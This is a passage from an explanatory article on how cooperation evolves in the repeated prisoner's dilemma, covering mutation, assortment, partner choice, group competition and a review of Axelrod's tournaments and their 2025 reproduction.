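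Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT in finite populations with mutation and selection. As García and Traulsen explain, the model slightly reduces TFT's payoff because it is more complex than the other two strategies. With that reduction, ALLD is the only one of the three that is strictly the best reply to itself. Yet the populations cycled from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD, and under some conditions they spent virtually all their time at TFT.

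A worked example makes the timing clearer. Suppose 100 players imitate by the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, δ is 0.9, TFT has no extra cost and every mutation is equally likely. The chance that a lone mutant takes over is then

- 0.044 for TFT in a population of ALLD,
- 0.01 for ALLC in a population of TFT,
- 0.87 for ALLD in a population of ALLC.

ALLC can also drift back to TFT with probability 0.01. The other jumps almost never happen.

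Defectors quickly replace ALLC, so the population spends little time there. It leaves TFT only when ALLC happens to drift all the way to 100%, which takes longer than TFT needs to displace ALLD. In the long run,

time at TFT = Nρ × time at ALLD + time at ALLC,

where ρ is TFT's chance of taking over from ALLD. If ρ is above 1/N, the population therefore spends more time at TFT than at ALLD. The condition for selection to favour a single takeover also determines which of the two strategies is more common over many cycles.

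The next table changes δ and the cost of playing TFT, measured in points per game.

| δ | Cost of TFT | Time at TFT | Time at ALLD | Time at ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 13% | 85% | 1% |

These proportions change gradually as δ rises, with no abrupt shift at TFT's minimum discount factor, and they also depend on β and N. Even a cost of 1 point, a thirtieth of what two TFT players earn from a game, makes ALLD by far the most common strategy, because ALLC then replaces TFT through selection rather than drift.

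### When some mutations are more likely than others

The cycle also depends on which new strategies players try. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared two patterns of mutation using all eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate in the first round, after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects.

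Under the first pattern, a mutant was equally likely to adopt any of the other seven strategies. TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. Under the second pattern, a mutant could change only one of the three choices. ALLD overtook TFT under much weaker selection, and the population spent less time cooperating.

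The second pattern removes the direct route from ALLD to TFT, because the two strategies differ in both their first move and their response to cooperation. A defector that changes its response to cooperation first becomes a suspicious TFT player, which ties with ALLD and can spread only by drift. In the worked example with 100 players, suspicious TFT takes over with probability 0.01, compared with 0.044 for TFT. A defector that changes its first move instead cooperates once and then always defects, and it does worse than ALLD. Defection therefore tends to last longer when players can change only one choice at a time.

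Neither pattern is clearly right, since real people might prefer to try strategies that resemble their current one, take less effort to follow or carry less risk. García and Traulsen also found that swapping the positions of two strategies in this scheme could make a different one the most common under strong selection. That strategy defects once and then always cooperates, and after the swap it was the only one that could beat every strategy a single change away.

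The effect is easiest to calculate when TFT and ALLD are the only strategies. With rare mutation, TFT is more common in the long run if

(rate at which ALLD players try TFT) × ρ(TFT) > (rate at which TFT players try ALLD) × ρ(ALLD),

where each ρ is the chance that a lone player of that strategy takes over. If the two rates are equal, this becomes the condition for risk dominance in a large population, which in the example is δ > 0.6.

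Now suppose TFT players try ALLD ten times as often as ALLD players try TFT. With β = 0.1, the δ above which TFT is more common rises from 0.61 to 0.64 in a population of 100, and from 0.64 to 0.75 in a population of 20. The bias matters less in larger populations because payoff differences have a stronger effect on which strategy takes over. If selection strength is finite, a large enough bias can outweigh any payoff advantage.

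In their 2025 paper, García and Traulsen studied the same eight strategies again and reported that the one that cooperates once and then always defects can become about as common as ALLD. When selection is not very strong, such strategies affect how a population moves between cooperation and defection, even though a modeller might leave this one out because ALLD does better.

### Frequent mutation in larger populations

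When mutation is not rare, new strategies can appear before the population has settled, so several can be present at once, which changes how drift affects cooperation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members imitate each other by the Fermi rule and can use any strategy that sets a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Every intended move had at least a small chance of going wrong.

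Populations of 100 players with a mutation rate of 0.01% cooperated little in many prisoner's dilemmas. Populations of 1,000 players with a mutation rate of 1% reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested, and learned to take turns when that paid more than steady cooperation (2R < T + S).

Most of these simulations used games that never ended. Nowak repeated them with a 0.1% chance of stopping after each round, so that δ was 0.999, and the results were essentially the same. This δ is very high compared with grim trigger's minimum, which was at most 8/9 in the prisoner's dilemmas used for most of the simulations, where T was at most 9, R was 1 and P was 0. The results therefore do not show how well cooperation does when δ is only slightly above the minimum.

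They do show that population size can matter a great deal when δ does not limit cooperation. Nowak reports the following results for a donation game that never ends, in which the cost is about 95% of the benefit and players can respond to the last two rounds.

| Population | Median share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Small populations usually lose cooperation by drifting towards unconditional cooperation (ALLC). In a larger population, mutation can maintain a mixture of cooperative strategies, which slows this drift. Nowak measured how long cooperation lasted in a similar game where players respond only to the last round. With 100 players, raising the mutation rate always shortened the periods of cooperation. With 1,000 players, raising it to about 0.03% lengthened them to roughly 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times as long as when mutation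 was very rare.

More frequent mutation also shortens periods of defection, because it produces strategies resembling TFT more often. In the same game, defection lasted around 100,000 generations at the lowest mutation rates and a few hundred at a rate of about 0.5%. Much higher rates undermine cooperation because random changes outpace selection.

Larger populations do better here, even though a lone TFT player has almost no chance of taking over a very large one. With 1,000 players and a 1% mutation rate, about ten players try a new strategy in each generation, so several reciprocators can be present together and earn R from one another. Very strong selection still hinders cooperation. With 100 players and a β of 10,000, populations were in a cooperative state at most about 15% of the time, because players almost never copied anyone who was doing worse.

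The results depend on the pattern of mutation, as in García and Traulsen's 2012 study. Nowak's mutants often had probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, where TFT and WSLS lie. When the simulations drew every probability uniformly from 0 to 1, far fewer games reached the highest payoff.

### Imitating only one's own kind

All these models assume that everyone has the same discount factor and might imitate anyone. But a patient player may have little to learn from an impatient one, because they value the same sequence of payoffs differently. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (Masuda, 2013) models an infinite population divided into two groups with different discount factors. Everyone plays against members of both groups but imitates only members of their own.

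Masuda uses the donation game and calls the cooperative strategy unconditional, but the strategy loses only one donation to a defector, so its payoffs are those of TFT or grim trigger. If the impatient group's δ is below c/b, the usual minimum for these strategies, its members always earn more by defecting and eventually all play ALLD. The question is whether the patient group can keep playing TFT.

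Let p be the patient group's share of the whole population. If all its members play TFT, each expects p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c. A member who switched to ALLD would expect pb, from exploiting each TFT player once. TFT does better if

δ > 1/[1 + p(b/c − 1)].

Here δ is the patient group's discount factor. When everyone is patient, p is 1 and the threshold is c/b again. A smaller patient group needs a higher δ, because its members lose a donation to each impatient player they meet.

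The condition is equivalent to p exceeding the tipping share x* for patient players. Masuda's result therefore extends easily to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the threshold for TFT and ALLD is (1 + p)/(1 + 3p).

| Patient group's share | Minimum δ for the patient group, b = 3c | Minimum δ for the patient group, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.51 |
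| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

If half the population is impatient, the threshold is the same as for risk dominance, because in both cases a patient TFT player has an even chance of meeting a defector.

Patience above this threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because universal defection is always stable too. For example, if b = 3c, the patient group is half the population with δ = 0.8, and the impatient group has already settled on ALLD, then TFT spreads in the patient group only if more than a quarter of its members already use it.

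When both groups have a δ above c/b, there can be three stable outcomes. If b = 3c and the groups are equal in size, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, all three are possible. Everyone may play TFT, everyone may play ALLD, or the patient group may play TFT while the impatient group plays ALLD. In the third case, at least 75% of partners would have to play TFT to make switching to it worthwhile for an impatient player, but only 50% do.

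Masuda also considers whether players would keep imitating only their own group. In the divided population, a patient player who copied anyone would sometimes adopt ALLD from the impatient group and earn less than other patient players. Selection would therefore work against copying across groups.

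## What if players can leave or tend to meet their own kind?

The minimum discount factors so far apply when players cannot leave a partner and meet each strategy in proportion to its share of the population. If players can leave and start over with a stranger who knows nothing about them, cooperation from the first round is never stable, however high δ is, but cooperation can still be stable after an opening phase of mutual defection. If players tend to meet others who use their own strategy, the minimums fall, and universal defection becomes much easier to overturn.

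### Defect and run

Suppose everyone cooperates with each new partner from the first round. A mutant can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. It earns 5 points in every round, while everyone else earns 3. Harsher retaliation doesn't help, because the mutant leaves before its partner can retaliate. TFT and grim trigger are therefore no longer stable. Graser and colleagues credit this result to the economists Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, who published it in 2009.

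The remedy is to make new partnerships unattractive at first. Suppose everyone defects for k rounds with each new partner, then cooperates, and leaves if the other player defects after that. Economists call the opening rounds a *trust-building phase*, although Graser and colleagues note that the trust comes from staying, not from defecting.

The condition for stability is the same as for the strategies that open with defection when retaliation has a complexity cost. A defector gains T − R once but has to go through the k opening rounds again, here with a new partner, so cooperating is at least as good if

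T − R ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)(R − P) = δ(R − P)(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

If k is 0, the right side is zero, so the condition always fails. If k is 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which gives the same minimum as for WSLS.

In this condition, δ measures patience. In Graser and colleagues' model, δ is instead the probability that a pair stays together after each round if neither player chooses to leave. Players who separate find new partners and keep playing. Comparing average payoffs per round in that model gives the same condition.

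| Opening defections (k) | Minimum δ with payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 | Minimum δ with payoffs of 15, 10, 0, −5 | Average points a round at δ = 0.9 (first game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never stable | never stable | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 2.18 |
| More and more | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.33 | approaches 1.00 |

For any δ above grim trigger's bound, (T − R)/(T − P), some finite number of opening defections makes later cooperation stable. The option to leave therefore delays cooperation without raising the δ at which some cooperation becomes possible. Near the bound, at δ = 0.51, players need five opening defections, and most pairs break up before completing them. Only about 3.5% of rounds are cooperative, and players average 1.07 points a round, barely more than under universal defection.

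### Leaving as a punishment

Leaving also lets cooperators escape defectors. If cooperators leave defectors and stay with each other, they spend more of their time together than they would under random matching. Graser and colleagues call this *endogenous assortment*, because it results from the players' own choices.

The next table illustrates this with average points per round, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. The cooperators defect twice with each new partner and then cooperate. If the partner then defects, they either leave, or stay and defect for ever, as in grim trigger.

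| Share of ALLD | Cooperators who leave | ALLD | Cooperators who stay and defect | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.62 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2.21 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 1.59 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

When defectors are rare, leaving punishes them less than staying and defecting does, because it frees them to exploit somebody else. When defectors are common, leaving helps cooperators much more than it helps defectors. At 90% ALLD, the cooperators who leave spend 46% of their rounds with one another, despite being only a tenth of the population. As a result, they need only about 1.7% of the population to do better than ALLD, while cooperators who stay and defect need 5.9%, the same as TFT.

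Graser and colleagues proved that, in the donation game, the strategy that leaves does better than the one that stays and defects whenever cooperation eventually prevails. Staying and defecting does better only when defectors are so common that ALLD will take over anyway.

Letting players leave does not prevent indirect invasions, because a mutant that never punishes can still drift in. But if ALLD arrives while the original strategy is still common, leaving makes it harder for ALLD to take over. Failed ALLD invasions also remove more of the players who never punish.

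Universal defection becomes less stable too. A strategy that defects once and then leaves earns the same as ALLD, so it can spread through the population by drift. Once it has spread, a mutant can defect once, stay, and cooperate only if its partner has also stayed. This mutant risks nothing, because the other players always leave before it cooperates, and two such mutants earn R from each other after the first round. This route out of universal defection works at any positive δ, whereas with fixed partners, escape requires δ above 1/5 in the example.

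Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with and without the option to leave, varying δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and b/c from 1 to 6. Cooperation was at least as common with the option at every combination of δ and b/c, and 42% more common on average, though they note that the exact figure depends on the range of b/c they chose. The option to leave increased cooperation overall even though it ruled out the equilibria in which players cooperate immediately.

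### Starting again with the same partner

In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied a game in which players keep the same partner but go back to the first round whenever their moves differ. Each player chooses a sequence of m moves and repeats the last one forever. With m = 3, two players who both choose D, D, C defect twice and then cooperate from the third round on. If one of them chooses D, D, D instead, their moves differ in the third round, so the defector earns T and both start again.

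A sequence that cooperates only from its last move has k = m − 1 opening defections. Russell and colleagues' condition for its stability is the same as the condition for players who can leave, because a defector again has to repeat the opening. For m = 3, they find that D, D, C becomes stable at

δ = [√(1 + 4(T − R)/(R − P)) − 1]/2,

which is 0.618 in the example. As m increases, the minimum approaches (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2. They also show that if the sequence with the longest opening is unstable, every other sequence that ends in cooperation is unstable too.

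Their convergence theorem shows where a population ends up, starting from almost any mixture of the eight sequences of three moves. It applies when T + P ≥ 2R, which holds with equality in the example. Let

φ = [(R − P)(δ + δ²) − (T − R)]/P,

with S set to zero. D, D, C takes over if φ times its share exceeds the share of D, D, D, and D, D, D takes over if the inequality is reversed. The other six sequences die out, and their initial shares make no difference. At δ = 0.9, φ is 1.42. If 10% of players start with D, D, C, it therefore takes over as long as fewer than 14.2% start with D, D, D.

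If D, D, C and D, D, D are the only sequences and δ = 0.9, the theorem gives D, D, C a tipping share of 41% of the population, compared with 1.7% for cooperators who open with the same two defections but can leave. The share is higher because a cooperator who cannot leave meets the same defector again after each restart and loses to it every third round. The minimum δ is the same in both games because it depends only on what a rare defector earns, and a rare defector faces a new opening phase in either game.

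Russell and colleagues also prove that pure defection's basin of attraction shrinks to nothing as m grows and δ approaches 1. But players may still defect for many rounds before they cooperate. With m = 20 and δ = 0.9, if two players both use the sequence with the longest opening, they defect for 19 rounds and average only 1.27 points a round.

Longer sequences also allow many more stable outcomes. When δ is close to 1 in the example, any sequence that begins with two defections and ends in cooperation is stable, whatever comes between. There are 16 such sequences of seven moves. In simulations from 100,000 starting populations, the sequences with longer openings tended to attract the most populations. The sequence with the highest payoff, in which cooperation starts as early as stability allows, attracted fewer as m increased.

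Accidental restarts raise the minimum discount factor. If a pair restarts with probability ε even though its moves agreed, δ(1 − ε) replaces δ in the stability condition. With ε = 0.1, the minimum δ for a sequence that opens with two defections rises from 0.62 to 0.69. If ε is at least (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 in the example, no sequence that ends in cooperation is stable at any δ.

### Meeting one's own strategy

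Players may also meet their own kind without choosing to, for example because they live near relatives or copy their neighbours. García and van Veelen give networks and groups as other sources of non-random matching. In a simple model of this *assortment*, each player meets somebody with the same strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Partners then stay together for the whole game.

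Assortment protects grim trigger because mutants who defect will sometimes meet each other. The most dangerous mutant defects in the first round, cooperates from then on with anyone who also defected, and keeps defecting against everyone else. Against grim trigger it gains T − R once and loses R − P in each later round. Against its own kind it loses R − P in the first round only. Grim trigger resists it if

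(1 − r)[T − R − δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)] ≤ r(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives

δ ≥ (1 − 2r)/(2 − 3r).

At r = 0 this is the usual 1/2. TFT needs a higher δ, because the mutant can alternate against it.

For ALLD, the most dangerous mutant is TFT. The calculation is the same as for Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters, with r as the share of meetings inside the cluster. In the example, TFT can invade ALLD if

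δ > (1 − 3r)/(1 − r).

Assortment also affects how far TFT can drift towards ALLC before defectors can enter. In a mixture of the two, ALLD stays out if TFT's share is at least

[T − R − r(T − P)]/[δ(1 − r)(T − P)].

The table applies these conditions to the main example.

| Assortment (r) | Grim trigger's minimum δ | TFT's minimum δ | TFT can invade ALLD if δ is above | Share of ALLC that lets ALLD into a TFT population at δ = 0.9 |
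|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | never | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | any δ | never |

A little assortment barely changes the minimum discount factor for stable cooperation, but it makes defection much less stable. At r = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, selection favours TFT as soon as it appears in a population of defectors. Without assortment, selection would favour TFT only after suspicious TFT had drifted in or TFT had reached its tipping share by chance. With or without assortment, a cooperative population becomes vulnerable only after a lot of drift.

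At r = 0.2 (third row from the bottom), grim trigger becomes stable at δ = 0.43, while ALLD remains stable until δ = 0.50. At r = 0.3 the order reverses, with ALLD losing stability first. When δ is between 0.14 and 0.36, neither ALLD nor any pure strategy that always cooperates with itself can resist every mutant, so a mixture of cooperation and defection is likely. At r = 0.5, even ALLC resists ALLD, and cooperation requires no future rounds.

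### What evolves with a little assortment?

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) simulated repeated games with assortment in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*. Their players were machines with a finite number of internal states. Mutation could eventually produce any such machine, so the strategies were not limited to a short list chosen in advance.

With repetition alone, the populations kept moving between cooperation and defection, and defection was much more common. Indirect invasions removed every equilibrium in turn. When van Veelen and colleagues added a small amount of assortment, the populations reached high levels of cooperation, mostly through strategies that cooperated conditionally.

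The thresholds in the example suggest why. Without assortment, populations leave both defection and cooperation only by drift. With a small r and a high δ, selection ends universal defection, while cooperation still breaks down only after drift. Assortment also gives the first few cooperators partners, and repetition lets them limit what they lose to everyone else.

### When groups compete

In *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, Cooney (2020) added competition between groups. The model has many large groups, each with its own share of cooperators. Strategies spread within a group according to the replicator equation, and groups with a higher average payoff produce more copies of themselves. λ measures the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

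In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defectors gain ground inside every group, but groups of cooperators outcompete groups of defectors. Cooperation can persist only if λ is above

λ* = θ × (D's lead in a group of cooperators)/(R − P).

D's lead is how much more a lone defector earns than the cooperators around it. The number θ measures how scarce almost fully cooperative groups are at the start, and equals 1 if every group composition is equally common. Below λ*, the whole population ends up defecting. Above λ*, there is a steady state with some cooperation, and Cooney conjectures that the population converges to it.

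Assortment and repetition both reduce the defector's advantage. To model repetition, Cooney replaces the cooperators with TFT players. With θ = 1 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaged per round, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Interactions within groups | λ* |
|---|---|
| One round, random matching | 1.00 |
| One round, r = 0.1 | 0.80 |
| δ = 0.4, random matching | 0.20 |
| δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1 | 0.08 |

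At δ = 0.4, TFT cannot resist ALLD in a single well-mixed population, but fairly weak competition between groups preserves some cooperation. Once δ is above 1/2, a group that starts above the tipping share of TFT players moves towards full cooperation by itself. If some groups start above that share, any competition between groups, however weak, then spreads TFT to the whole population.

Repetition can also change which groups do best. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, groups earn the highest average payoff in a one-round game when one player in six defects. No amount of competition between groups can produce this best mixture, a difficulty Cooney calls the "shadow of lower-level selection". If the cooperators use TFT, groups without any defectors do best once δ is at least 1/5. For assortment alone to have this effect, r would have to be at least 1/3.

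Cooney's groups are very large, so dividing the population does not raise TFT's minimum δ as it would with small groups. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* therefore compares divided populations with well-mixed ones of the same total size. Small groups can help cooperation spread once it exists while making it harder to establish.

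## What did Axelrod's tournaments find, and do the findings hold up?

TFT won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and it still usually wins when researchers rerun the second one. It does well against opponents that mostly cooperate with it, but it loses its lead when errors sometimes change a player's move, when the field includes many modern strategies, or when games are short.

A tournament measures how many points a strategy earns against a particular set of opponents, while the stability analysis tests whether a population using that strategy could resist invasion by other strategies.

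### The first tournament

For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod invited game theory experts to submit programs to play the iterated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries. Each entry played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that cooperated half the time. Axelrod ran the tournament five times and ranked the entries by average score.

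Two players would each score 600 if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. TFT, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, averaged 504.5. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4.

The eight highest-scoring entries were the eight that Axelrod classed as *nice*. He calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, but for this tournament he also included programs that didn't defect first until the last couple of rounds. The nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice entries earned about 600 points from one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other entries.

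Two of the other entries strongly affected that order, and Axelrod calls them "kingmakers". One, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose whatever would score highest in the long run. It initially assumed that opponents would not react to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. TFT punished these defections and then forgave them, which led Downing's program to cooperate, and TFT scored 597 in that match. Grim trigger, which James Friedman had entered, responded by defecting for the rest of its match against Downing's program and scored 207.

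TFT did not always restore cooperation. Johann Joss entered a version of TFT that also defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In one game against TFT, its first unprovoked defection came in round 6, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. A second in round 25 led both to defect for the rest of the game. They finished with 236 and 241 points, when they could have had 600 each by cooperating throughout.

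Axelrod attributes TFT's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It never defects first, makes exploitation unprofitable, and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Because it is clear, an opponent can easily work out that only cooperation works well against it.

But Axelrod tested additional programs and found three that would have beaten TFT in this field. One was tit for two tats, which would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample program, so any of them could have won by submitting it unchanged. A version of Downing's program that began with more optimistic assumptions would have averaged 542.

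### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second tournament with 62 entries and RANDOM. The entrants came from six countries and ranged from a ten-year-old computer hobbyist to professors in eight disciplines. All had received a detailed analysis of the first tournament. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT, which won again.

The rules gave each game a 0.00346 chance of ending after every move, which corresponds to δ = 0.99654. Half of all games would last more than about 200 rounds, and the average would be 289. Axelrod drew five lengths from this distribution in advance and used them for every pair. The lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, an average of only 151. The players did not know the lengths, so they could not plan to defect in the last round.

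The first tournament had suggested that forgiving strategies would do well, and many entrants in the second acted on that finding. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice. John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Two revised versions of Downing's program finished in the bottom half.

Other entrants had expected their opponents to be forgiving and tried to exploit them. An entry called Tester defected in the first round to see how its opponent would respond. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated to make amends and then played TFT. Otherwise it cooperated for two rounds and then defected every other round, a pattern that tit for two tats never punishes. Another entry, Tranquilizer, usually cooperated for the first dozen or two rounds and then began to defect occasionally.

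With games averaging 151 rounds, full cooperation earned each player 453 points. TFT scored 452 against Tester and 446 against Tranquilizer, while tit for two tats scored only about 227 against Tester. But the exploitative strategies, Tranquilizer and Tester, came only 27th and 46th overall because they lost too many points against opponents that retaliated.

Being nice still helped. Fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. That one was again Friedman's, which placed 52nd. It scored about 158 points against Tester, barely more than one a round, because Tester's opening defection lost both players nearly all the gains from cooperation.

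TFT won narrowly, averaging 434.7 points a game, while the runner-up, Danny Champion's entry, averaged 433.9. To test whether a different mix of opponents would have changed the result, Axelrod found five entries that could each represent a larger group of similar opponents. A strategy's scores against these five predicted its overall score well. He then recalculated the scores six times, each time giving five times the weight to one of the five groups or to the part of the scores that the five entries did not explain. TFT won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other. It also kept its lead in a simulation in which successful entries became more common over time.

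These variations only reweighted the submitted strategies, so they could not show how TFT would do against strategies nobody had entered.

### The 2025 reproduction

Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because its code is lost. The second tournament's entries survive as Fortran code, but the final program that ran them does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) changed the old code only as much as needed to run it on modern computers. They connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for running these tournaments. The library keeps score and calls the original code for each move, so the researchers did not have to guess what each entry was meant to do.

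They ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same five match lengths. TFT won 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, which had originally come third, won 31%. Seven other entries together won 5%. The winner can differ from run to run because some entries choose moves at random. TFT was the most likely winner in 1980, but Borufsen's entry had a reasonable chance of beating it.

Borufsen's program usually behaves like TFT, with added rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks how much its opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, the program switches to defection.

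The next table compares average points per round. The original figures are Axelrod's scores divided by 151.

| Entry | Original score | Reproduced score | Original rank | Reproduced rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.879 | 2.878 | 1 | 1 |
| Champion | 2.873 | 2.791 | 2 | 12 |
| Borufsen | 2.859 | 2.861 | 3 | 2 |
| Cave | 2.833 | 2.826 | 4 | 4 |
| Adams | 2.828 | 2.826 | 5 | 3 |
| Harrington | 2.818 | 2.826 | 8 | 5 |

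Of the original top fifteen, only Champion's score changed by more than 0.01. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places, which is unsurprising because the scores are so close. Roger Hotz's entry came last both times.

Champion's program cooperates for ten rounds and plays TFT for the next fifteen. After that it defects, with some probability, only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time. Knight and colleagues found a bug in the surviving code. The program does not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of a match, so a count left over from an earlier match would make the next opponent look more cooperative than it was.

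The researchers corrected the bug for their reruns. They don't know whether it affected the original results, because Axelrod may have run each match separately, which would have reset the count to zero each time. They also tested a new version of Champion based on Axelrod's written description, and it again changed rank more than any other leading entry. The version that came second in 1980 may have differed from the surviving code.

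Another of Axelrod's results, that scores against the five representative entries predict overall scores, holds up even better than the reproduction suggests. Knight and colleagues found that these scores explained 95.7% of the variation in overall scores, and they compared this with an original figure of 97.9%. But in Axelrod's book 0.979 is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the comparable figure is its square, 0.96.

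The reruns also show how favourable the field was to TFT. On average, entries cooperated in 75% of their moves, and the leading ones almost always cooperated with one another. Knight and colleagues note that the entrants already knew TFT had won and often designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it.

Every run used the same five match lengths, so the 63% figure reflects only variation from random moves. It does not measure how much the result depended on Axelrod drawing unusually short matches.

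### Adding new opponents

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. They took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and worked out which strategy would have won if any one to four of them had been added.

| Strategies added | Possible fields | TFT wins | Borufsen's entry wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
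| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The 63% and the 85% in the first row measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that TFT's chance of winning increased, although the researchers interpret the first row that way. The 63% is a share of individual runs, in which luck can decide the winner. For the table, the researchers used results from 250 repetitions of each match length, which removes most of the luck, and counted one winner for each field. TFT has the highest average score in the original field, so by this method it would win with no additions. Adding one strategy therefore makes TFT lose in 32 of the 209 cases. The paper does not explain why TFT does better with four additions than with three.

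TFT remains hard to beat when nearly all its opponents come from the original tournament, but adding a modest number of well-chosen strategies can displace it. Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, which had tested *zero-determinant* strategies. These enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, Borufsen's entry second, generous TFT third and TFT fourth. Other zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking.

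The largest field had 272 strategies, combining the original entries with the library's. Borufsen's entry ranked highest among the originals, in 16th place. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it were trained by computer rather than designed by hand. They cooperated with other strong strategies but took advantage of weaker ones, which TFT never does.

The trained strategies had an advantage in this field because, as Glynatsi and Knight (2020) point out in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, developers had trained them to do well against the strategies in this same library. Their success shows that a strategy can do better than TFT against a known and varied set of opponents, but not that the trained strategies would do as well against unfamiliar ones.

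A strategy's score can also depend on whether its author submitted other strategies. In a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another. Most sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a few teammates, and the team's programs took the top three places without needing to be good strategies for someone playing alone.

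### Adding mistakes

In Axelrod's tournaments, each program always played the move it selected. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed. TFT, which is prone to runs of retaliation after a mistake, no longer won, and Borufsen's entry finished tenth, ahead of TFT.

| | No mistakes | 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, all entries | 75% | 65% |
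| TFT's cooperation | 92% | 70% |
| Winner's cooperation | 92% | 61% |

The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average entry. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written different programs if they had known that moves could go wrong.

Some of the original programs nevertheless cope well with mistakes. In the field of 272 strategies, the best of them came 16th with no mistakes, fifth with 1% mistakes and third with 5%. The researchers suggest that these programs were too elaborate for the cooperative field of 1980, where their extra rules helped little.

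Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in randomly chosen groups. They ran about 1,150 tournaments in which each move had at most a 10% chance of going wrong. A strategy called DBS came first in at least half of those it entered. Unlike TFT, DBS was designed to tell a mistake from a change in the opponent's behaviour.

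### Would a different format have produced a different winner?

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that TFT's success depended on Axelrod's choice of tournament format, scoring method and payoffs. The first author, Amnon Rapoport, entered the first tournament with William Stein and came sixth. He is a different person from Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TFT.

To test the format, they used the published scores from the first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a three-way final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions.

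| Entry | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41% | 30% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 40% | 25% |
| TFT | 42% | 11% |
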